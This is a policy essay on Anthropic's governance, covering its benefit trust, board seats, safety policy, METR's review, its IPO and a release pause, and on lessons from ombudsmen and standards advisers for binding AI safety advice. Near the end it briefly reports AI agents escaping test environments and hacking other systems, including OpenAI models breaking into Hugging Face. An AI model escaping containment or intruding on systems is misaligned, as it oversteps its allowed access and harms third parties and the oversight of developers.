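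Anthropic says the Trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety. The first group, in 2023, included Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, who left in 2024 and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) complains instead that Fontaine's appointment brings the company closer to the American security establishment.

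The trustees' backgrounds affect how much deference they can expect. Anthropic's managers may well take Bernanke's advice about unemployment, but they have less reason to think he can tell whether a model is deceiving its testers.

### Four seats out of seven

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the registration statement US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. According to the *Form S-1* (2026), the Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The stock carries no right to profits and no vote on other matters that go to shareholders generally.

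The board has seven seats, and the Trust fills four. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post from earlier that month, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who held the seats. The Trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom a class of investors had elected.

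That vacancy mattered because the six directors could split 3 to 3 between those the Trust had chosen and the others, and the company's certificate at the time let the chief executive break a tie. The Trust could have had a 4 to 3 majority by filling the seat, but it still hadn't done so in October.

Even a full set of four directors would not simply do what the Trust wants. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Trust can remove a director who gets that balance wrong, but it can't cast the director's vote. It can probably influence a decision about a model most directly through the board's safety and risk committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, the committee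 consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the Trust had chosen.

The trustees also advise the board and management on critical decisions, especially about the risks of AI. In this role the Trust is an ordinary advisory body. Loops notes that the company must tell the Trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This notice gives the trustees time to persuade their directors, but not a veto.

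Reports differ on how far the Trust's power extends. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the Trust as able to block important decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's S-1 expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions could be right if the Trust blocks decisions through the directors. That would work for a merger that takes months to arrange, but much less well for a model due to be released within days.

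The Trust and management have had no known public disagreement, and the Trust is not known to have removed a director. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the Trust. The trustees can use it to criticise the company while keeping their posts, whereas Axon's advisers resigned. But Anthropic publishes the report, and the trustees may be settling disagreements in private or holding back unwelcome advice.

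### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. The share lapses if the group that holds it includes fewer than three founders for 90 days, but the Trust's own stock has no expiry date.

An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that shareholders could apparently change or abolish the Trust, and that outsiders could not check because the terms were secret. The terms have since become public. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which have no financial value but carry votes on a few protected matters. They lose those shares if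 they join a rival, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and forced their board to reverse its dismissal of Sam Altman. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff would have a vote as well as the power to make that threat. If the Trust installed directors who then dismissed Dario Amodei over a dangerous release, the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the Trust without anyone having to resign.

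This may be a sensible protection against five trustees making a terrible mistake. It could even help the Trust, since employees worried about a model could refuse to join the founders. But the Trust's strongest sanction then depends on how much of the staff agrees with it.

### Who decides about a model

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. The chief executive and Jared Kaplan, who became the Responsible Scaling Officer that year, are both among the seven founders who control the Class F share, so two members of that group made the main decisions.

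In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found no immediate answer in Anthropic's prospectus to who would decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, said he didn't think he had seen "any explicit mandate" to defer to the board.

Anthropic has also changed what it promises. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that the policy's third version, published in 2026, abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about a model's risks. He also objected that a separate compliance framework had no binding rules on using models inside the company. Dario Amodei replied that both changes were needed for flexibility, and listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model and blocking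 many biology requests (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

Amodei's reply is somewhat persuasive, because a careful company that stops alone may lose its customers to a careless one. But a trustee or director can no longer warn management that it is about to break the company's written promise to stop. This is close to a remit change, because Anthropic rewrote the standard before anyone publicly invoked it.

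The third version does give outsiders a larger role. Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risks of its models, and in some circumstances it asks outside experts to review them, with access to passages the public can't see. One reviewer is METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has also agreed to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei wants the law to require this of every leading developer. None of these reviewers can stop a release, but they can report what they found to the company and then to the public.

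### METR's assessment and the threshold

According to Mowshowitz, METR had by late October questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report, while agreeing that the risk was low. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research.

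In a separate review that month, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The criticism was unwelcome, but it mattered because if models speed up the work of building better models, the company has less time to notice a dangerous ability before the next one arrives.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers speed up too. That is a respectable reason, and METR had seen the evidence itself. But readers had to take METR's word for its main conclusion, and Anthropic decided which evidence they could check. A company that wanted to make the criticism harder to follow would have benefited from the same redactions.

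On 9 November Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The next day, according to its *Announcements* page, it launched the roadshow for its share sale, a series of presentations to investors by its managers. The same day, it said in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress.

That threshold applies if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration. Anthropic said it was relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. METR's estimate was largely about what had already happened. Anthropic therefore moved towards METR's view that something important had changed, without saying that METR had been right about Anthropic's existing models.

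METR may have forced the admission. The five-day gap and the order of events are consistent with that, and METR's public criticism would have made silence more awkward. But Anthropic had the internal data before METR did and could have reached the same conclusion from it. Anthropic had also read METR's assessment before 5 November, because it had redacted it, so the public dates are weak evidence of when anyone inside the company changed their mind.

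The share sale may also explain the disclosure. Investors can sue a company that leaves something important out of its prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to want the threshold disclosed before the roadshow. METR's argument may have persuaded Anthropic to disclose it, and securities law may have set the deadline. Judging how much each mattered would require knowing what Anthropic's managers planned to say about the threshold before they saw METR's draft.

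### The pause of 30 November

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

It is unclear who decided on the pause. Amodei's announcement shows that he accepted it as chief executive, but he and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have chosen it themselves, the board's safety committee could have asked for it, or the trustees could have advised it. There is no public evidence that the trustees did, but if so, this would be the most important known case of Anthropic following their advice.

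If the pause was a response to METR's warning, it is also an odd one. METR was concerned about models that speed up research inside Anthropic. Pausing general release keeps new models from the public, but it doesn't by itself stop the company from training them or using them in its own research. The pause fits better with worries about misuse by customers, or about models that behave badly once many people have access to them.

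Still, Anthropic gave something up by pausing. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that the company would not slow down on its own, so pausing without its competitors was more than he expected. Anthropic gave up less at first because it had released its strongest models only three weeks before, but it will lose more each time a competitor releases a better one. The length of the pause will therefore be better evidence of restraint than the announcement.

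### What a stock listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Shareholders may now demand profits, and management may stop listening to the trustees. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) described the listing as a test of Anthropic's mission and said the filing left the company "wiggle room".

The new shareholders can't apply that pressure with their votes. Anthropic warned them in the filing that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote". In that respect the founders and trustees are safer from impatient investors than the managers of most listed companies.

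But a share price affects people who do have power. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78, valuing each founder's holding at $17 billion to $19 billion. If a delayed model cut the price by 10 percent, each founder would lose nearly $2 billion on paper in a day. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which weakens their personal motive to protect the price. Employees who own shares may have made no such pledge, and under Mowshowitz's reading the founders need the employees' votes to overrule the Trust.

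Anthropic also needs a great deal of money. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power and has $131 billion on hand. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so a long pause could reduce Anthropic's funding as well as its sales. Most of this pressure existed before the listing, but a falling share price would make it harder to raise the money elsewhere. The gain from ignoring advice to wait, which is G in the inequality G ≤ pS + R + dV, has become larger and much easier to see.

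The listing arguably strengthens the Trust instead. In early October, loops was asking Anthropic to publish the agreement that governs the Trust. Less than three weeks later, the company filed it as a public exhibit with the S-1. A trustee who believes management is breaking the agreement can now point to a text that journalists and lawyers can read. Investors can also sue over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic takes a legal risk if it misdescribes the Trust's powers or the state of its safety work.

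Under US securities rules, when a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, the company normally has to report the resignation within four business days and describe the disagreement. If Anthropic were listed and a director elected by the Trust resigned over an unsafe release, the public would therefore learn why.

However, the rule covers directors, not trustees. Anthropic could reject the Trust's advice about a model without making any false statement, and it has no obvious duty to tell investors that the trustees had objected. Outsiders also can't tell how long Anthropic could pause before missing the revenue targets tied to Google's money, because those targets are blacked out in the exhibits.

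The listing probably makes the Trust's advice harder to follow when a delay would be expensive, and makes it riskier for Anthropic to mislead people about its safety work. These effects don't cancel out, because a company that faces lawsuits over inaccurate promises can protect itself by making fewer or vaguer ones instead of keeping them. Anthropic had already dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally before it filed to go public, so the listing isn't needed to explain that change. But the listing does give the company's lawyers a reason to advise against restoring the commitment.

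## Ways to make safety advice harder to override

An AI company's chief executive can usually reject what its safety advisers recommend. Research on other advisory bodies gives less support than one might expect for fixing this by making the advice binding.

### Does binding power raise compliance?

Many countries let people request government documents and appeal to an information commissioner if an office refuses. Some commissioners can order disclosure, while others can only recommend it. In *More Power to You?*, Holsen and Pasquier (2015) compared two that could give orders, in Scotland and India, with two that could not, in Germany and Switzerland. They interviewed 37 people, including commissioners' staff, officials, people who had appealed and outside experts.

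About the same share of appeals led to disclosure in Scotland as in Switzerland. The Scottish commissioner could take a defiant office to court for contempt but had never done so. In India, an earlier study of more than 7,500 decisions found that offices eventually obeyed only 20 to 30 percent of the orders for full disclosure. Indian commissioners could fine officials but couldn't force them to pay or have them punished for contempt. They imposed penalties in only 0.3 percent of cases between 2005 and August 2008. One expert said some commissioners feared being humiliated if officials ignored their fines.

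The study is good evidence that binding power can fail when nobody enforces it, but weak evidence that enforceable power makes no difference. It covers only four countries, and India was much poorer and more corrupt than the other three. The comparison between Scotland and Switzerland also leaves out requests that never led to an appeal. An official who knows that the commissioner can force disclosure may release a document at once, so Scotland could have had far more disclosure overall than Switzerland despite similar results on appeal. The Scottish commissioner thought the power mattered, because public bodies had largely ignored an earlier voluntary code.

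Ombudsmen seem to do well without binding power. Creutzfeldt, O'Brien and Nowicki (2021), in *Comparative Report on Ombuds*, a draft for a Council of Europe project, wrote that most public bodies follow ombudsmen's recommendations, even though ombudsmen usually can't force them to. They gave no figures for this. They also warned that binding powers could make the work more legalistic and spoil the informal settlements that ombudsmen are good at. Reif (2011), in *Transplantation and Adaptation*, suggested strengthening human rights ombudsmen in other ways, such as letting them inspect closed institutions and bring court cases.

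International bodies have a more mixed record. *International Human Rights Recommendations at Home* (Haglund, Hillebrecht and Read) tracked 2,559 rulings and recommendations on women's rights that 47 European states received between 2007 and 2016. States complied fully with 1,005 of them (about 39 percent), and the researchers recorded inaction on 788 (about 31 percent). The data include binding judgments from only 13 leading European Court of Human Rights cases, so they offer little basis for comparing binding and advisory bodies. Most of the information came from the governments themselves, which probably makes compliance look better than it was.

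Truth commissions investigate abuses after a dictatorship or civil war and recommend reforms. Selvik, Rudling and colleagues built a database of 960 recommendations from 13 Latin American commissions (*The implementation of truth commission recommendations*). Rudling reported in *Can Colombia be a model for the post truth commission period?* that governments had acted on most of them at least partly. The book chapter *A Cross-National Analysis of Implementation* (2022) contrasts this with the common expert view that governments mostly ignored such reports.

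*Examining Compliance with Domestic Human Rights Bodies* applied a statistical model to 11 of these commissions. Compliance was lower when a commission made many recommendations. Governments were more likely to carry out legal reforms and less likely to carry out measures dealing with past abuses. The strength of civil society and how the country had moved to democracy made no significant difference, but the effects of factors that vary between countries are hard to detect with only 11 commissions. *Explaining the Timeliness of Implementation of Truth Commission Recommendations*, which covered nearly 700 recommendations from ten commissions, did find that governments acted faster after transitions in which one side had won.

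None of this proves that the commissions caused the reforms, since a new democracy might have passed many of them anyway. Promising to obey a commission also didn't guarantee compliance. El Salvador made its commission's recommendations mandatory, according to Rudling, but the Supreme Court's judges refused to resign when the commission called on them to do so in 1993.

These results suggest that an AI safety board would get more compliance by making a few specific recommendations about future models than by issuing a long list. But the board should not take this too far, because it can also raise its compliance rate by asking for less.

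### Binding orders

A binding order takes the decision away from the company if somebody will enforce it. Scotland's commissioner could go to court to enforce its orders, and public bodies knew it. OpenAI's directors had undisputed authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but they couldn't make his staff accept it.

The main drawback is that people may become less candid with an adviser they fear. The officials who drafted Switzerland's information law decided against giving the commissioner binding power partly for this reason. They thought that fear would damage the commissioner's relationship with government offices, and that mediation would work better if the mediator couldn't impose an answer. The commissioner's own staff disagreed and told Holsen and Pasquier that they would like the power. An AI safety board has the same problem, since it depends on engineers and managers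 to tell it what went wrong in testing. If one worrying result could cancel a launch, some of them would be tempted to understate it.

A company could reduce this problem by letting its safety board delay a model temporarily instead of vetoing it permanently. For example, a majority of the board could hold back a model for 30 days, after which the company's directors would have to vote publicly on whether to extend the delay. A mistaken delay would then last a month, and managers would have less reason to hide things from the board. The board would also have time to ask for more tests, which is often what it needs most.

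The stop would still work only if the company chose to honour it. A legislature could change that by letting a regulator ask a court to enforce it, as Scotland's commissioner can.

### Comply or explain

Good advice is more embarrassing to reject when the recipient has to give reasons, as Meta and Europe's banking authorities do. But if nobody judges those reasons, almost any explanation is enough.

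English courts can review a minister's decision to reject an ombudsman's findings. Between 1996 and 2004, the British government published leaflets encouraging people to stay in company pension schemes, without warning them that they could lose their pensions if the scheme was wound up. The Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the leaflets were misleading and amounted to maladministration, but the minister responsible rejected the findings. Four pensioners who had lost most of their pensions took the minister to court and won, according to Landmark Chambers, a group of barristers.

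The Court of Appeal upheld their victory in *Bradley v Work and Pensions Secretary* (2008). It held that an ombudsman's findings don't bind a minister, but that a minister needs a cogent reason to reject one. Preferring another view, even a reasonable one, is not enough. The judges thought no reasonable minister could have disagreed with the finding about the leaflets. According to Oxford University Press's notes on the case, the minister had to decide again, this time accepting that there had been maladministration.

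In *Equitable Members Action Group v Her Majesty's Treasury*, a 2009 case about the failed insurer Equitable Life, the judges said that the test applied directly only to an ombudsman's findings, not to a recommendation that the government pay compensation. A minister therefore has much more freedom to accept the findings but refuse to pay than to reject the findings.

An AI company could make the same distinction between findings, such as "this model can help a novice make a biological weapon", and recommendations, such as "delay the release until the safeguards improve". The company could let its chief executive reject a recommendation after giving reasons, but reject a finding only after getting new test results. An executive who wanted to release the model anyway would then have to accept the risk openly instead of denying it. This would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which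 was about whether the model could work autonomously for long periods.

The main drawback is delay. The ombudsman reported on the pension leaflets in March 2006, and the Court of Appeal ruled in February 2008. An AI company could release several generations of models in that time, so its explanation would have to come before the release to be of much use. A legislature could require the company to send the finding and its reply to a regulator a week or two before the release. Lawyers would probably draft many of the replies, and some would contain very little, but even a bland reply would show that the company had rejected a finding.

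### The right to publish

Britain has been changing the powers of the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards for several years, which makes it possible to see what publishing advice adds. The adviser investigates whether ministers have broken the Ministerial Code, a set of rules on conduct. The prime minister appoints the adviser and decides whether a minister stays in office.

In November 2020 Sir Alex Allan, then the adviser, found that the home secretary, Priti Patel, had broken the code by bullying civil servants. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, disagreed and kept Patel in office, and Allan resigned, according to the Institute for Government's *Independent adviser on ministerial standards*. Johnson then appointed Lord Geidt but refused to let him start his own investigations. Civil Service World's *PM blocks new standards adviser from launching own investigations* quotes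 Johnson's objection that this power would invite "vexatious complaints".

Johnson partly gave way in May 2022, during the scandal over parties held in Downing Street during COVID-19 restrictions. The adviser could now start an investigation if the prime minister consented, and the UK Government's *Revisions to the Ministerial Code and the role of the Independent Adviser* said the prime minister would normally do so. If Johnson refused, Geidt could say so publicly (Civil Service World's *PM’s standards adviser says Partygate probe didn’t encroach on his remit*). Geidt resigned the following month anyway, after months of strain and a final dispute about trade policy. The job was vacant for about six months until Rishi Sunak appointed Sir Laurie Magnus.

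Keir Starmer's government strengthened the role again in November 2024. Magnus now only had to notify the prime minister before investigating, as he explained in the UK Government's *Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). He could also require the government to publish his advice "in a timely manner". In January 2025 Tulip Siddiq, a Treasury minister, asked him to examine allegations about her links to the former government of Bangladesh. He reported eight days later, and she resigned the same day. Angela Rayner, the deputy prime minister, resigned that September after another of his investigations, according to the Institute for Government.

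The new powers can't be the only reason later prime ministers obeyed. Sunak dismissed the Conservative Party chairman, Nadhim Zahawi, within hours of Magnus reporting serious breaches of the code. That was in January 2023, almost two years before Starmer's changes. Sunak had promised integrity after Johnson's scandals, and both Sunak and Starmer may have been glad to lose a minister who had become an embarrassment. Magnus has not yet had to report against a minister whom the prime minister was determined to keep.

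Publication can also give an adviser influence beyond formal rulings. In his 2026 *Letter from the Independent Adviser to the Prime Minister*, Magnus found that a minister, Simons, had not breached the code. But he told the prime minister to consider whether Simons still had his confidence, given the "distraction and potential reputational damage". A minister might reasonably complain that this was political advice, not a judgment about standards.

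The main drawback of publication is that people tell the adviser less. Ministers give Magnus private details about their shares, their relatives' jobs and their tax affairs. Few would do so freely if he might publish everything. The UK Government's *Terms of reference for the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards* deal with this by keeping his advice about ministers' interests confidential while letting him require publication after an investigation.

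AI companies could copy that arrangement. Discussions between the safety board and engineers would stay private, but the board could publish its vote and a short explanation within 30 days of a release. Some test results would help criminals or competitors, so the company should be able to ask for redactions, but the board should have the final say, perhaps after consulting an outside security expert. A legislature could require publication, which would let outsiders calculate how often each company overrides its board, as researchers have done with the FDA.

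Publication won't help much if nobody notices. A Swiss official told Holsen and Pasquier that newspapers reported court decisions but never the information commissioner's recommendations.

### Protected appointment and tenure

The British adviser's improved powers come from documents that the prime minister issues. The role has no basis in law, according to the Institute for Government, so a future prime minister could withdraw the powers or leave the job empty again.

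Germany protects its information commissioner better. Parliament elects the commissioner for five years, and the government can't remove one for giving unwelcome advice. When Holsen and Pasquier did their study, the commissioner also had the same pay grade as a department head. One expert told them this mattered in Germany because the commissioner could speak to a ministry's leadership as an equal. The commissioner couldn't order disclosure but could send a formal complaint to the top of a ministry and name uncooperative offices in a public report.

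This protection is weaker because a commissioner can serve a second term. In 2024 the governing parties chose not to reappoint Ulrich Kelber, who had often criticised ministries over data protection and was willing to continue. They may have had other reasons, but a commissioner who wants a second term now has reason to worry that criticising ministries could hurt their chances. A single, longer term would remove that worry.

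OpenAI's leadership appoints its Safety Advisory Group for one year at a time. Members could instead serve a single term of three or four years, staggered so that no chief executive could replace everyone at once. Only independent directors should be able to remove a member early, and they should have to publish the reason. Members who are employees would still depend on the company for pay and promotion, so at least half could come from outside. A two-year ban on working for the company after leaving the group would address the problem that arose when a trustee left Anthropic's Trust to become an Anthropic executive.

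The main drawback is that the same rules protect bad advisers. If members of the US vaccine committee had been impossible to dismiss, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. couldn't have removed the old panel in 2025, but a later health secretary couldn't have removed Kennedy's appointees either. Long terms also do more harm in a field that changes as fast as AI, where an expert's knowledge can become badly outdated in three years. A legislature could require these protections for any safety board that a company mentions in its legal filings, while leaving the company free to choose the members.

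### A legal backstop

Legal penalties can make advice harder to ignore, as they did for the water agency in the Klamath case, even if the adviser has no power. AI companies now face two important backstops.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and must not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

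Under SB 53, a company that promises in its published framework to have a safety board review every major release could break the law by skipping a review. But the law doesn't require the company to follow the board's advice, and if the framework lets the chief executive reject it, doing so is legal.

The penalty is also small. Suppose a company would lose $50 million by delaying a model for a month. In the inequality G ≤ pS + R + dV, G is $50 million and pS can't be more than $1 million, even if the company is certain to be caught. Most of SB 53's influence on a large company must therefore come from bad publicity or from the evidence a violation would provide in other lawsuits.

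The European Commission can impose much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. Even a 10 percent chance of the maximum fine would be an expected loss of €120 million, which might well exceed the gain from launching a month earlier.

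The European law also lets a scientific panel of independent experts formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The Commission can then use these powers to demand information or test the model itself. It doesn't have to act on the alert, but companies have good reason to take the panel's warnings seriously because the panel can bring in a regulator.

Nobody yet knows how firmly the Commission will use its powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the law offers the least protection during development, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

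These laws have already affected what companies write down. OpenAI says the framework it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which was among the three abilities in its older Preparedness Framework. The law seems to have widened the range of risks OpenAI formally addresses, though critics think the newer document makes weaker promises about some of those risks.

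The main drawback of a backstop is that a written warning can become evidence. A company's lawyers may tell managers not to ask the safety board a question unless they already know the answer, or suggest that board members raise their doubts by phone. A legislature could counter this by requiring a written opinion from the board before every major release. It could also let courts fine a company more if it ignored a warning that proved correct, and less if it followed the board's advice in good faith.

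### Dario Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the leading companies. Governments would be able to block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

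The best argument for such a law is that it would apply to competitors too. A company that delays a model on its own safety board's advice may lose customers to one that doesn't, but it loses much less if every leading developer has to wait. In the inequality, the law would reduce the gain from ignoring advice as well as increase the punishment. But it could only cover companies within the government's reach, and AI development could move abroad, much as risky lending moved to firms that US bank supervisors didn't cover.

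David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to control, often by keeping out smaller rivals. The charge deserves to be taken seriously because Anthropic can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and it would have much influence over how officials define a risky model. Many qualified evaluators have worked for the leading companies or hope to.

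But a company trying only to protect its position probably wouldn't have proposed these rules. A waiting period most hurts the company with the strongest model, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. A government that could block risky training could block Anthropic's. Lawmakers could also protect start-ups by exempting companies below a certain size, as SB 53 does for its main duties. The details will matter more than Amodei's motives, particularly who appoints the evaluators and whether they can later work for the companies they examined.

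### The case against stronger boards

A stronger board can do more damage when it is wrong. Suppose a company develops 20 models, one of which is dangerous. Its safety board has an 80 percent chance of stopping the dangerous model and a 10 percent chance of wrongly stopping each safe one. On average, it will stop 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about 70 percent of its stops will be mistakes. The board is still worth having if releasing the dangerous model would do more than about 2.4 times as much harm as wrongly stopping a safe one. That seems likely if the danger is a catastrophe, but much less so if it is an embarrassing chatbot. Even a good board would therefore look wrong most of the times it stopped a model, and executives could use that record to argue for abolishing it.

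Delaying a model's release can do harm that a safety board may not notice. A model that can find flaws in software helps people repair them as well as exploit them, so holding it back can leave hospitals and power companies less secure. The people a release would have helped usually don't know it, while harmful releases are widely publicized. A board that expects blame only for releases has a reason to be too cautious.

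More power also makes a board more attractive to capture, as it did with the US vaccine committee. If an AI safety board could stop a product worth billions, the company, its competitors and the government would all pay far closer attention to who sat on it.

Finally, advisers may soften their rulings when these become binding. A member of an advisory board can say "I'm worried about this model" at little personal risk, but may want to be nearly certain before saying it if it would stop a launch. Something similar may have happened in India, where one information commissioner told Holsen and Pasquier that he issued fines but tried persuasion first, because he didn't think orders alone would work there.

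This is an objection to relying on binding power alone. Of the appeals that closed during investigation in 2010, Scotland's commissioner settled 37 percent without a formal decision, and used formal decisions when staff wanted to set a precedent or put a failure on record. An AI safety board could similarly publish its doubts as ordinary advice and reserve the power to stop a release for the few models it thinks are too dangerous to leave to the chief executive. If the board then expressed fewer doubts about similar test results, that would be a sign that its new power had made it timid.
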